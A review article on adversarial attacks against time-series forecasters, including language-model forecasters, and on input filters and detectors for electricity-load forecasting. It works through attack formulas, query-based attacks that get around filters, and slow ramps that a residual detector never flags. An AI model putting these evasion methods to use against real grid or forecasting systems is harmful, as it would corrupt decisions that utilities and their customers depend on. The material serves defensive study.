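# Cleaning and screening tampered inputs before time-series forecasting, and how these defences fare against black-box attacks

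## How a forecast can be attacked through its input, and where a defence can stand

Time-series forecasting estimates a quantity's future values from its past ones. Power companies use it to forecast electricity demand, shops to forecast sales and airlines to forecast bookings. A forecaster, the model that makes the estimate, takes in one list of numbers and returns another, so anyone who can alter the incoming list can alter the forecast without touching the model. Researchers call a deliberate alteration of this kind an adversarial attack, and it can be small. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that crafted changes usually did more damage than random noise of the same strength.

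One defence is to retrain the forecaster so that it tolerates altered inputs. Another is to leave the forecaster unchanged and place in front of it either a filter that cleans every input or a detector that flags suspicious ones. The term "cleaning defence" covers both filters and detectors.

### A forecast and its error

Take a utility that records the electricity demand of a region every hour. Demand averages 1,000 megawatts (MW). The forecaster receives the last 96 readings, four days' worth, and returns estimates for the next 48 hours. (Liu and colleagues used the same lengths in their experiments.) As a function:

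(ŷ₁, …, ŷ₄₈) = f(x₁, …, x₉₆)

The history is the past readings x₁ to x₉₆, and the hats on ŷ₁ to ŷ₄₈ mark them as estimates. An hour later, the oldest reading is dropped, the newest is added, and the forecaster runs again. Other forecasters take T values as input and predict τ values, and f can be anything from a linear regression to a large language model adapted to numbers.

Two days later the utility knows the true demand, y₁ to y₄₈, and can score the forecast. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the size of the misses, and the mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares:

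MAE = (|y₁ − ŷ₁| + … + |y₄₈ − ŷ₄₈|) / 48

MSE = ((y₁ − ŷ₁)² + … + (y₄₈ − ŷ₄₈)²) / 48

A forecast that misses by 10 MW in each of 48 hours has an MAE of 10 and an MSE of 100. A forecast that is exact for 36 of those hours and misses by 40 MW in the other 12 has the same MAE but an MSE of 400, so an attack that ruins a few hours shows up more clearly in the MSE. Some papers, such as *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a wide review of the field, give both measures as sums without dividing by the number of hours. This changes the scale but not the ranking of forecasts over the same hours.

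Neither number shows whether a forecast tends to be too high or too low. The textbook chapter *Error measures* separates accuracy, the closeness of a forecast to actual demand, from bias, a systematic error in one direction. A forecast that is always 10 MW too low has the same MAE as one that alternates between 10 MW too low and 10 MW too high, but a utility that relies on the always-low forecast buys too little power every hour.

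### What an attacker may change

A perturbation δ is a list of 96 numbers that the attacker adds to the history, so that the forecaster receives x + δ in place of x. The result is an adversarial history if the forecast goes wrong. Without a limit the exercise would be trivial, since a history full of zeros ruins any forecast and any operator would notice it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, set two limits at once:

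‖δ‖₀ ≤ rT  and  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The limit on ‖δ‖₀, the number of nonzero entries in δ, means the attacker may change at most a share r of the T readings. The limit on ‖δ‖∞, the size of the largest single change, means no reading may move by more than ε. With r = 0.25 and ε = 20 MW, the attacker may change up to 24 of the utility's 96 readings, each by up to 20 MW in either direction.

The share of readings altered matters because an attacker may not be able to reach them all; *INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks at every time step as often impractical. The choice of readings matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that the readings nearest the forecast were the most sensitive, and by default altered the end of the history.

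Studies define a small perturbation differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Liu and colleagues allowed changes of 2% of a dataset's mean, which would be 20 MW here. Zhang and colleagues tied ε to the variance of the history, with multipliers from 0.25 to 1 in their main comparison. On a history scaled to have variance 1, a multiplier of 1 lets every altered reading move by a full standard deviation, which few operators would call subtle. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, drop the size limit and require only that the perturbation raise no more alarms than clean data would. They argue that the risk of detection constrains real attackers more than any fixed size limit does.

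An attacker who falsifies a reading at the meter must give it the same false value in every history that includes it, a constraint that a formula for one history leaves out. With a forecast every hour, a single reading appears in 96 successive histories. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) argues that earlier attacks ignore this constraint and are therefore impractical for manipulating real data.

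### Aiming without the true future

An attacker on an image classifier knows the right answer, because the picture is there to look at. An attacker on a forecaster does not, because the next 48 hours have not happened. In principle the attacker wants to

maximise over permitted δ:  L(f(x + δ), y)

where L is an error measure such as the MSE. But nobody has y at the time of the attack. Liu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues after them, put the model's own clean forecast in its place:

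maximise over permitted δ:  L(f(x + δ), f(x))

In the running example, the attacker submits the unaltered history, records the 48 estimates, and then searches for the permitted perturbation that moves the forecast furthest from them.

This works when the clean forecast is good, since moving away from it then mostly means moving away from the truth. But it can also make a forecast more accurate. If the clean forecast for 6 pm was 40 MW too high, a perturbation that lowers it by 40 MW makes it exact. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a query-based attack on a forecaster called UniTS made its forecasts of US births about 1% more accurate on average, though this may be due as much to the attack's weakness as to its direction.

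An untargeted attack only pushes the forecast away from a reference, while a targeted attack steers it towards a sequence the attacker chooses. Zhang and colleagues made such sequences by altering the clean forecast, for instance by scaling it, flipping it or adding a steady drift. A drift of 5 MW per hour would leave the utility's forecast nearly right for the first few hours but 240 MW off in the last. Targets that reshaped the whole forecast were easier to hit than targets that moved only selected hours.

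Anand and Pappas include the true future values in their attack objective because they want a worst case to train against. Damage figures from such an attack may overstate what an outsider could achieve.

### What an attacker may know

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how each of the 96 readings affects the error. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves every reading a little in the direction that raises the error, trims the result to stay within the limits, and repeats; Zhang and colleagues ran 300 rounds. White-box access is realistic where the utility runs the model itself. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of open models from public repositories and versions that utilities maintain in-house.

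A black-box attacker lacks the model's parameters but may still be able to query it by submitting histories and reading the forecasts. Raising one reading slightly and measuring how the forecast changes gives an estimate of one entry of the gradient. A complete estimate for 96 readings takes 97 queries. TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster that customers reach only through an online service, cost Ma and colleagues $99 a month for 10,000 calls, enough for about a hundred complete estimates. Other methods need fewer queries. The Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA) tries a small change in a random direction, keeps it if the error grows and reverses it otherwise. Liu and colleagues' method, Directional Gradient Approximation, also needs only queries.

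An attacker who can query the forecaster rarely or not at all can use a black-box method called transfer. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, uses its gradients to craft a tampered history, and sends that history to the real forecaster in the hope that the two models share a weakness. Anand and Pappas found that even an attacker with no access to the forecaster can exploit its nearly linear response to small changes. Their attack caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. The small step size probably makes their attack look stronger by comparison, but the attack clearly did damage.

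How much white-box access helps an attacker depends on the model. On an electricity dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that PGD raised the error of TimesFM, a forecaster from Google, by about 27 times its clean value, averaged over several perturbation limits, while SimBA raised it by about 1.5 times. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE, a model that sends each input through a selection of its subnetworks, adding 37% to the error while PGD added 19%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the routing disrupts the gradients. A forecaster or defence that withstands PGD may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who can only query the model.

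An attacker who does not know the forecaster's parameters can still know about the defence, for example that the utility smooths its data. An attack that uses such knowledge is adaptive, and authors differ on how much they assume the attacker knows. Ma and colleagues define the adaptive attacker as one with full knowledge of the defence. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, assume an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its calibrated settings. Anand and Pappas assume one who knows the detector's exact threshold.

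### Where tampering can happen

The 96 readings pass through other systems before they reach the forecaster. Ma and colleagues list smart meters, networked sensors, the SCADA systems that monitor industrial equipment, and third-party data feeds. They also cite field evidence of weaknesses in inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, which would let an intruder alter or fake their measurements. In the system that Shi and colleagues describe, meters report to a local control centre, which runs the forecaster. The forecast informs the market bid of a virtual power plant, an operator that pools many small generators and consumers, so a false meter reading can lead to a wrong bid for electricity.

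How hard a given perturbation is to make depends on where the attacker enters. To hide 20 MW by tampering with meters alone, the attacker must control meters that together carry at least 20 MW, which means thousands of households. Someone who intercepts the summed series on its way to the forecaster, a man-in-the-middle attack, needs only one connection. Being able to alter the data does not by itself let an attacker query the model. Shi and colleagues assume their attacker can do both, which is reasonable for a public service like TimeGPT but less obviously so for a model inside a control centre.

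Petropoulos and colleagues warn that adversaries can manipulate related inputs and leave the target series, here demand, intact. If the utility's forecaster also used temperatures, a detector that checked only demand would miss a heatwave faked in the temperature data.

### Three places for a defence

Adversarial training works on the forecaster itself. Its usual objective is

minimise over θ:  average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

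where θ stands for the model's parameters and S for the set of permitted perturbations. The formula reads most easily from the inside out. For each training history, find the perturbation that does the most damage; then choose the parameters that make the average of these worst errors as small as possible. The true values y are available this time, because training data lie in the past. Anand and Pappas describe the problem as a game in which the designer commits to a forecaster and the attacker replies. In practice they train on clean data, generate attacks against the result, and then train further on attacked histories paired with the clean outcomes.

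Their gain was modest, at most a 10% lower MAE under attack. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, report a much larger gain for household electricity, where root mean squared error fell by 72.41%. Their defences included training the model on the kind of noise they expected from the attacker, and a gain of that size probably depends on predicting that noise well. This adversarial training also requires access to the model's weights, so a utility that rents its forecaster as an online service can't use it.

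A filter g turns each history into another history, and the utility uses f(g(x)) instead of f(x). The filter always returns an input, so the utility always gets a forecast, but clean histories are filtered too. A three-hour moving average turns an evening peak of 1,200 MW, with 1,100 MW on either side, into 1,133 MW. It removes most of the extra 100 MW whether that was tampering or real demand. An attacker who adds 20 MW to every reading can still shift the filtered history by the full 20 MW, because averaging leaves a constant shift unchanged. Shi and colleagues tested two standard smoothers on histories that their detector had flagged, some of them clean. Forecast error rose by more than 1% in 12.7% of cases after Savitzky–Golay smoothing and in 10.8% after Kalman smoothing.

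A detector computes a score for each history and compares it with a threshold. Histories that pass go to the forecaster unchanged, so most clean ones are not distorted. When a history is flagged, the utility still needs a forecast to buy power for tomorrow. Shi and colleagues first try to repair the flagged history with a filter calibrated against a similar clean stretch of the same customer's past. If no stretch is similar enough, they use a persistence forecast, which carries recent values forward. This forecast has to start from readings that the utility still trusts, or it carries the tampering forward as well. It may also be worse than the forecast it replaces, especially when the detector has mistaken an unusual but genuine day for an attack.

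### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector receives ten histories, six clean and four adversarial, and flags one of the clean ones and three of the adversarial ones. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean histories that the detector flags, here 1/6 or 17%. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of adversarial histories that pass as clean, here 1/4 or 25%. Anand and Pappas instead use FAR for "false alarm rate", which is the FRR defined here.

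A stricter threshold might catch the fourth adversarial history but also flag a second clean one, giving a FAR of zero and an FRR of 33%. A utility can choose its FRR in advance, as Ma and colleagues do, by collecting clean histories and setting the threshold so that, say, 1% of them are flagged. It cannot choose its FAR this way, because that rate depends on the attack, and testers can measure it only for attacks that somebody has tried. A utility that screens one history an hour screens 8,760 a year, so even an FRR of 1% would produce about 88 false flags in a year without a single attack.

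A filter flags nothing, so it has neither rate. Its mistakes appear only in the forecasts, so a fair test has to report the MAE or MSE on clean histories as well as on attacked ones. Forecast error matters for detectors too, because a FAR of 25% means that the detector missed one perturbation in four, but the ones it missed could be harmless or could ruin the forecast.

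## The 2025 attack on language-model forecasters and the defences its authors proposed

Liu and colleagues presented their query-only attack on forecasters at AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, in May 2025. Both Ma and colleagues and Shi and colleagues have since used it to test their own defences. In the original paper, Liu and colleagues also recommend filters and detectors, but they did not test them.

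### Two queries and one choice

Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA) is meant to push a forecast towards a target sequence of white noise, which for the utility means 48 independent random draws with no daily cycle. Liu and colleagues argue that attacks on forecasters work better when they aim for a specific sequence than when they only try to move the forecast away from the clean one.

The attacker submits the utility's true history and records the forecast. Then the attacker nudges each of the 96 readings up or down by a random amount of at most 10 MW, submits the nudged history, and checks which of the two forecasts lies closer to the noise. In symbols:

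g = [L(z, f(x + θ)) − L(z, f(x))] / θ

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Here θ is the list of 96 nudges, z is the noise target, L is the total distance between a forecast and the target, and ε is the size of the final perturbation, 20 MW in this example. The division and the sign apply to each reading separately, so every reading rises or falls by exactly 20 MW.

The numerator is a single number shared by all 96 readings, so its sign can only keep the random pattern of ups and downs or flip the whole pattern. A complete gradient estimate takes 97 queries but provides far more information, because it sets each of the 96 signs separately. In a linear forecaster that gave all 96 readings equal weight, a perturbation with every sign right would move the forecast about twelve times as far as a random pattern does on average. Flipping a pattern in a linear forecaster reverses the direction of the forecast's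 shift without changing its size, so the two queries determine only the direction.

The published formula also seems to have the wrong sign. If the nudge brings the forecast closer to the noise, the numerator is negative and g has the opposite sign to the nudge at every reading. Adding ε · sign(g) then moves the history against the nudge and the forecast away from the noise. Moving the forecast towards the target noise would require a minus sign, but the project page of Liu and colleagues has a plus in both the formula and the code for TimeGPT. A plot on the page shows attacked forecasts drifting towards a normal distribution, so the experiments may have used a minus sign, or the target may matter less than the description suggests.

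### Large effects, small effects and the noise control

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets: two of electricity-transformer temperatures (ETTh1 and ETTh2) and one each of exchange rates, weather and Istanbul traffic. As in the running example, each forecast used 96 readings to predict the next 48. The control was random noise of the same strength as the attack, 2% of the dataset's mean.

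LLMTime writes the readings out as digits and has a general-purpose language model continue the string. The study ran it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA and Mistral. Time-LLM leaves a language model unchanged and trains a small layer around it that converts time series into and out of a form the model can process. TimeGPT was trained on time series from the start. For comparison, the study also included iTransformer and TimesNet, two networks that contain no language model.

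The attack severely damaged some forecasts. On Istanbul traffic, GPT-4's MSE was 0.805 with clean histories, 0.883 with noise and 1.417 under attack, so the attack added nearly eight times as much error as the noise did. TimeGPT's MSE on exchange rates went from 0.256 to 0.329 with noise and 0.578 under attack. But its MSE on ETTh1 barely rose, from 0.059 to 0.060.

In several cases, plain noise raised one or both error measures at least as much as the attack did, so querying the model gave the attacker no advantage on those measures. This happened with TimesNet on exchange rates (both measures), Time-LLM on ETTh1 (MSE), iTransformer on ETTh2 and Istanbul traffic (MSE), and Mistral on weather.

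Part of the spread may come from the 2% rule, because a dataset's mean depends on where its scale starts, which doesn't affect how hard the data are to forecast. If temperatures average 10 °C, 2% of the mean is 0.2 degrees, but if the same temperatures are recorded in kelvin, it is 5.7 degrees. An exchange rate that stays close to its mean can vary so little that a 2% change is large by comparison, which would make the attack on it look strong.

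The white-noise control also doesn't show how much of the damage comes from DGA's queries, because white noise has a different shape. DGA adds a random pattern of +20s and −20s to a history, while white noise makes many small changes and a few large ones. The natural control is a pattern of +20s and −20s with the signs chosen by coin toss, without any queries. At equal strength, this pattern and white noise would do about equal harm on average to a linear forecaster. The large gaps in the study must therefore come from the way language models respond to such patterns, from the shape of the perturbation, or from how the study matched the strengths.

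Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters built on language models are more vulnerable than the others, because the errors of iTransformer and TimesNet increased much less under attack. The evidence for this is weak because the attack, DGA, makes only one binary choice. The two networks may be robust, or DGA may be bad at finding their weaknesses.

### The claim about filters and detectors

Liu and colleagues propose defending forecasters with filters and detectors. They say these defences are "particularly effective against black-box" attacks and need few resources. The second claim is plausible when the alternative is retraining a large model.

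This is plausible because DGA relies on the difference between two forecasts, and a filter that shrinks the nudge shrinks that difference. A language model that samples its output can also return two different forecasts for the same history. Once this variation exceeds the effect of the nudge, the attacker's one choice is effectively random. Query budgets are also tight. Zhang and colleagues allowed ZOO, a finite-difference attack, 500 queries against histories of 128 readings. That is enough for fewer than four complete gradient estimates, and ZOO was the weakest attack they ran.

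The attacker may also tune the perturbation against a forecaster without the defender's filter. A utility that rents TimeGPT would run its filter on its own computers, so an attacker querying TimeGPT from a separate account would see forecasts made from unfiltered inputs. The utility's filter would then distort the perturbation before it reached TimeGPT. The attacker could apply the same filter before each query, but would first have to guess which one the utility uses.

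This protection mostly disappears if the filter runs on the provider's side or if the attacker can query the utility's own system. The attacker's queries then pass through the filter, so the returned forecasts already include its effect.

### Querying through a linear filter

Take a forecaster simple enough to check by hand. It predicts the next hour by assuming that demand will change by as much as it did in the last one:

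ŷ₁ = x₉₆ + (x₉₆ − x₉₅) = 2x₉₆ − x₉₅

An attacker with a limit of 20 MW per reading raises x₉₆ by 20 and lowers x₉₅ by 20, and the forecast rises by 60 MW. Now the utility adds a filter that replaces each reading with the average of itself and the two before it. The forecaster is the same as before, but filter and forecaster together compute

ŷ₁ = (2x₉₆ + x₉₅ + x₉₄ − x₉₃) / 3

After filtering, the perturbation crafted on the bare forecaster raises the forecast by only 6.7 MW. Anyone who tested the filter this way would report that it removes 89% of the damage.

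An attacker who queries the filtered system instead finds that raising x₉₆ by 3 MW raises the forecast by 2 MW. The same increase to x₉₅ or x₉₄ raises it by 1 MW, while the same increase to x₉₃ lowers it by 1 MW. Changing the other 92 readings has no effect. The attacker can work out every coefficient in the formula from these results without knowing that the system uses a moving average. The best perturbation raises the last three readings by 20 MW each and lowers x₉₃ by 20 MW.

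| Perturbation | Rise in forecast without filter | Rise in forecast with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the bare forecaster | 60 MW | 6.7 MW |
| Tuned by querying through the filter | 20 MW | 33.3 MW |

The same holds for any linear filter and linear forecaster. If the filter multiplies the history x by a matrix G and the forecaster multiplies the result by W, the forecast is WGx, and adding a nudge θ to the history changes the forecast by WGθ. Each query measures the combined effect of W and G, so the attacker doesn't need to separate them. A complete estimate still takes 97 queries.

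The filter cut the worst case from 60 MW to 33.3 MW, and an attacker cannot recover the difference by making more queries. But the filter also adds error on clean data. When demand climbs steadily by 30 MW an hour, the unfiltered forecaster is exact and the filtered one is 30 MW too low. That error, on an ordinary morning with no attacker, is larger than the 26.7 MW by which the filter reduces the worst case.

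Real filters are often nonlinear, which makes the attack harder but doesn't change the basic method. A filter that rounds demand to the nearest 10 MW can erase a 3 MW change, so the attacker has to make larger changes. If a filter adds random noise, the attacker has to repeat each query and average the answers. A detector may also flag the altered histories, and a run of nearly identical submissions would look odd to anyone who reads the logs.

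### Evidence from image classifiers

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) ran query attacks on image classifiers with ordinary processing steps, such as resizing or compression, placed in front. Even though every query passed through the processing step, the attacker needed a perturbation up to seven times as large to change the label as without it. Shrinking an image discards most of its pixels, and an attacker who does not know which ones wastes queries and perturbation on pixels that do not affect the result. The paper also cites work in which adding small random noise to the input hampered all query attacks of this type then known.

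Much of the protection vanished once the attacker identified the processing step. Identifying it took about 50 queries for a crop, 70 for JPEG compression and 632 for an arbitrary resize, and an attacker can reuse the result for every later image. Attacks adapted to JPEG compression or coarse rounding needed no more perturbation than attacks on the undefended classifier if the attacker accepted any wrong label. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label mostly still needed a larger perturbation, up to about 50% larger. Neural networks that compress or denoise the image gave more protection against informed attackers. An attacker who knew about one such denoiser needed a perturbation of 10.5, compared with 24.4 for an uninformed attacker and 3.6 with no defence.

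Those attackers saw only the label the classifier chose. A forecaster returns 48 numbers per query, which reveal much more about any filter applied to its input and probably make that filter easier to identify or simply to measure.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-tested defences that had already passed their authors' own tests. Two of them clean the image before classification: PixelDefend, which moves it back towards typical images, and a guided denoiser. Under evaluations like the original ones, both kept 75% accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues attacked defence and classifier as one system, accuracy fell below 10% with PixelDefend and to zero with the denoiser. They used gradients where these were available and useful, so an attacker limited to queries might not match every result. Where gradients failed,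 they used SPSA, a method related to DGA but more thorough, which nudges the input in both directions, averages many estimates and repeats the step many times. SPSA needs only queries, so an attacker could in principle run it on a forecaster.

They also explain that the earlier tests went wrong by following a common procedure: crafting attacks on the undefended model and then passing them through the defence. In the moving-average example, this gives the reassuring 6.7 MW. One of their models kept almost all its accuracy against attacks transferred this way but lost all of it against attacks aimed at the defended system.

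### Later tests of the attack and the defences

Ma and colleagues ran DGA on TimesFM 2.0, which the original study had not tested, and again on TimeGPT and Time-LLM, using three energy datasets. The MSE rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 29% for Time-LLM on power demand in northern Illinois and to more than five times its clean value for TimeGPT on Romanian consumption. These figures are a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds, because the team made sure it had worked before testing their detector, which compares forecasts from shortened histories. They give the perturbation scale as 0.2, which is hard to compare with 2% of a mean, and their results include no noise control.

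In the same experiments, DGA raised the MSE of TimesFM on the Illinois data from 0.182 to 0.330, while PGD, which had access to the model's gradients, raised it to 0.673 at the same scale. DGA added less than a third as much error as PGD. The project page *Attack LLMs in TS* lists a successor by two of the original authors, Temporally Sparse Attack, which alters only some of the readings.

Shi and colleagues tested both kinds of defence proposed in the 2025 paper on TimesFM 2.5 and Time-LLM. Their filter uses a wavelet transform to split a history into slow and fast components, then shrinks the fast ones. They measure relative squared error, which is a history's squared distance from the clean history divided by the clean history's variation around its mean. On demand data from American grid regions, the filter cut this error for histories attacked with DGA by 35%, from 2.42 to 1.58.

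A score above 1 means that the perturbation is larger than all the ordinary variation in demand. A few nearly flat histories can inflate the average score, and probably did on a dataset of individual customers, where the average fell from about 519,000 to 204,000. Even so, the tampering does not look as subtle on either dataset as a 2% limit would suggest. The attack may have been unusually easy for the defence to detect and unusually hard to undo.

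A cleaner history also did not always make the forecast much better. On the regional data, the same 35% improvement in the history brought Time-LLM's forecasts 50% closer to the clean ones, but TimesFM's only 10% closer. Across all three datasets, recovery under DGA ranged from 39% to 63% for Time-LLM and from 9% to 45% for TimesFM.

On histories that the detector had flagged, the adaptive filter that Shi and colleagues use for repairs removed 62% of the input error. Standard filters removed less, with 43% for a wavelet filter with fixed settings, 36% for Kalman smoothing and 32% for Savitzky–Golay smoothing. All of them ran in under 3 milliseconds, so Liu and colleagues were right that such defences need little computation. But "particularly effective" overstates how well they work, since even the adaptive filter left more than a third of the error in place.

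The detector did better, with F1 scores against DGA from 0.78 to 0.99, depending on the dataset, the forecaster and the training method. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct. Flagging every history would score 0.67 when half of them are adversarial, so 0.78 is modest and 0.99 is excellent. TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detector scored between 0.15 and 0.32. But Shi and colleagues trained their detector on labelled examples of the same attacks they tested it on, and a utility facing a new attack would not have such examples.

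They assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, but they report no experiments in which the attack queries the forecaster through the filter or adjusts to the detector's decisions. Their figures therefore correspond to the 6.7 MW case in the moving-average example, and they did not measure the equivalent of the 33.3 MW case. Anand and Pappas did include a detector in the attacker's problem, for a different type of forecaster. With a simple detector based on a norm (a single measure of size), an attack that required no knowledge of the forecaster raised its MAE on US births from 379 to 922.

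## Anomaly detection in electricity load forecasting

Meters break and communication links lose readings, so power companies were cleaning their data years before anyone attacked a language-model forecaster. Petropoulos and colleagues describe an entry to a 2014 energy forecasting competition that screened its load (demand) data against a fixed threshold before forecasting. A later version calculated the threshold from the data.

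A threshold works well against a broken meter, because a reading of zero or 10,000 MW stands out in a region that averages 1,000 MW. But an attacker can choose a value the utility might plausibly have recorded, such as 1,080 MW on a warm afternoon, and can alter a whole day of readings so that each is consistent with those around it. Yue (2018), in *Assess the Impact and Evaluate the Response to Cybersecurity Issues (AIERCI)*, an overview of a project at Brookhaven National Laboratory, judged existing methods inadequate against coordinated attacks. Those methods were designed to find single odd readings or readings that were odd in their context.

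A utility fits its load forecaster to years of past readings and then feeds it the latest ones, so an attacker can use false data to corrupt the model, its input or both. Corrupting the training data is known as poisoning.

### Scaling, ramping and random attacks

Researchers have few recorded attacks to test detectors on, so they make their own from templates. In *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) give formulas for three common templates, which they used to train a forecaster that tolerates attacks better, partly because detectors miss some attacks. Below, xᵢ is the true reading in hour i, xᵢ* is the false one, and the attack runs from hour s to hour e.

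A scaling attack multiplies every reading in the period by the same factor λ:

xᵢ* = λxᵢ

With λ = 1.1 over the last 24 hours of the utility's history, every reading of 1,000 MW becomes 1,100 MW.

A ramping attack grows until the middle of the period, m, and then shrinks again:

xᵢ* = [1 + λ(i − s)] xᵢ  up to hour m

xᵢ* = [1 + λ(e − i)] xᵢ  after hour m

If true demand stays at 1,000 MW over the same 24 hours, a ramp attack with λ = 0.01 raises the readings by 10 MW an hour to 1,110 MW, holds them there for a second hour, and then brings them back down to 1,000 MW. The scaling attack starts with a jump of 100 MW, while the ramp never changes the readings by more than 10 MW from one hour to the next.

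A random attack applies the scaling formula to a randomly chosen share p of the readings. With p = 0.25 and λ = 1.1, 24 readings scattered over the four days rise from 1,000 to 1,100 MW.

Tang and colleagues tried scaling factors from 0.4 to 2 and ramp rates of up to 1, which doubles the reading after one hour. Attacks that large are easy to see. The templates also don't use the forecaster, so an attacker who follows one needs no queries or gradients but cannot tell which changes would hurt the forecast most. A detector that catches all three templates may still miss a perturbation tuned to the model.

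### Residuals and the slow ramp

Many detectors compare each reading with a benchmark, the value they expected, and flag the reading if the difference is too large:

rₜ = xₜ − bₜ,  flag if |rₜ| > τ

Here bₜ is the benchmark, rₜ is the residual and τ is the threshold. The weak point is the benchmark, which usually depends on recent readings, including false ones. Suppose the utility sets τ at 50 MW and moves its benchmark a fifth of the way towards each new reading:

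bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + 0.2rₜ

Suppose also that true demand stays at 1,000 MW. When the scaling attack begins, the residual is 100 MW and the detector flags the reading. The benchmark then moves towards the false readings, so the next residuals shrink to 80, 64, 51 and 41 MW. The detector flags the first four false readings and accepts the other 20. By the time the attack ends, the benchmark is close to 1,100 MW, so the detector also flags the first four accurate readings.

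The utility can prevent this by leaving flagged readings out of the benchmark, but that does not stop the ramp, because the detector never flags it. Under a ramp of s MW an hour, the residual approaches s/0.2, the level at which the benchmark rises as fast as the readings. For 10 MW an hour, the residual therefore never exceeds 50 MW. An attacker who kept ramping up for four days, instead of turning back halfway, could add 960 MW without a single flag. In general, if the benchmark moves a share α of the way towards each reading, any ramp slower than ατ stays hidden.

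A benchmark that ignored new readings altogether would catch this ramp in its sixth hour. It would also flag the first real heatwave.

Neural benchmarks can fail in the same way. Madabhushi and Dewri (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, tested detectors that forecast a household's consumption for the next minute from the previous 60 readings. In one test they added 12 kW from 3 to 6 a.m., far more than the household normally used at that time. A simple network's forecasts rose to the new level so quickly that the residual stayed small and the detector missed the attack. Their score also divides each forecast error by the average of all earlier errors, so errors made early in an attack can make later ones look normal.

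Across many attack sizes and frequencies, the detector with the simple network caught an average of 55% of the attack readings and flagged 48% of the clean ones, which is little better than chance. A network with convolutional and recurrent layers adapted less to the surge. It missed only 4% of readings in attacks of constant size, but 20% in ramping attacks. It also flagged 6% to 8% of clean readings, and even 6% would mean 86 false flags a day for a meter read every minute. The attacker in this study switches on hacked appliances, so the extra consumption is real, but falsified meter readings would produce the same pattern.

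Madabhushi and Dewri then retrained the simple network on histories in which they had altered the last reading. It now caught 99% of the readings in constant attacks and 80% of those in ramping attacks, and flagged about 5% of clean readings. A benchmark can therefore learn not to follow sudden jumps, though the retraining worked less well against ramps.

### Naming the template

A detector built around the attack templates can use an attack's shape as well as its size. *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection for Load Forecasting Under Cyberattacks* (Cui, Wang and Yue, 2019) builds one in three steps.

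Cui and colleagues first forecast the load with a neural network. They then use k-means clustering, which sorts values into k groups around their averages, to turn the forecasts into a benchmark and a second series they call scaling data. The simplest such series would be each reading divided by its benchmark. For the utility, it would be 1.00 in hours without an attack and 1.10 during the scaling attack.

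In the second step, a naive Bayes classifier identifies the template. It calculates how probable the observed features would be under each template, treating the features as independent, and picks the most probable template. The features include the cumulative distribution of the scaling data, which records how many values lie below each level. This separates the ramp attack, which has many intermediate values, from the scaling and random attacks. It cannot separate those two in the utility's example, because both produce 72 ratios of 1.00 and 24 of 1.10. To tell them apart, the classifier needs at least one feature that depends on the order of the readings.

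The last step finds when the attack happened and how large it was. A history of 96 readings contains 4,656 unbroken stretches, and the detector has to consider many values of λ for each. Dynamic programming saves work by solving small problems first and reusing the answers. For example, the misfit for hours 73 to 96 is the misfit for hours 73 to 95 plus one more term. If the detector finds a scaling attack with λ = 1.1 from hour 73 on, the utility can divide those readings by 1.1 to recover the true ones. A detector that only flags attacks doesn't provide the information needed to do this.

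Cui and colleagues tested the detector on thousands of simulated attacks and found that it worked with "relatively high accuracy". They compared it with symbolic aggregate approximation (SAX), a common method that converts stretches of a series into letters so that unusual patterns appear as unusual words. The simulations provide little evidence of how the detector would handle an attack that follows none of the templates. The classifier chooses among three shapes, so it would have to label such an attack as one of them or treat it as clean, and the estimate of λ would then mean little. The first step also depends on a neural forecast, which a slow ramp may already have shifted.

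### Detecting long anomalies from their edges

*Descriptive Analytics Based Anomaly Detection for Cybersecure Load Forecasting* (Yue, Hong and Wang, 2019) addresses attacks that last for many hours. In the middle of a long scaling attack, a false reading of 1,100 MW looks normal because the readings before and after it are also 1,100 MW. Only the first and last false readings are next to true ones.

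Their basic detector, the integrated solution, combines several statistical checks. The hybrid version alternates it with a forecaster:

1. The integrated solution marks the anomalies it can find.
2. The forecaster replaces them one at a time, in order, with its own estimates.
3. The integrated solution runs again. Some false readings that it missed now stand next to a repaired value, so they are easier to find.
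4. The cycle repeats until no new anomalies appear.

In the utility's example, replacing the false reading in hour 73 with about 1,000 MW exposes the one in hour 74, and so on through the attack. But by the end, the forecasts rely on a day of the model's own estimates, and errors can build up. A real jump in demand might also trigger the same series of replacements.

Yue gives results from a simulation with 500 samples. The attack size in the table appears to be the fraction by which the attack changed the load. The hybrid columns show results for the more sensitive of two settings.

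| Attack size | Missed by SAX alone | Missed by integrated solution | Missed by hybrid | Clean data flagged by hybrid | Mean percentage error with hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 67.2% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 2.1% | 1.84% |
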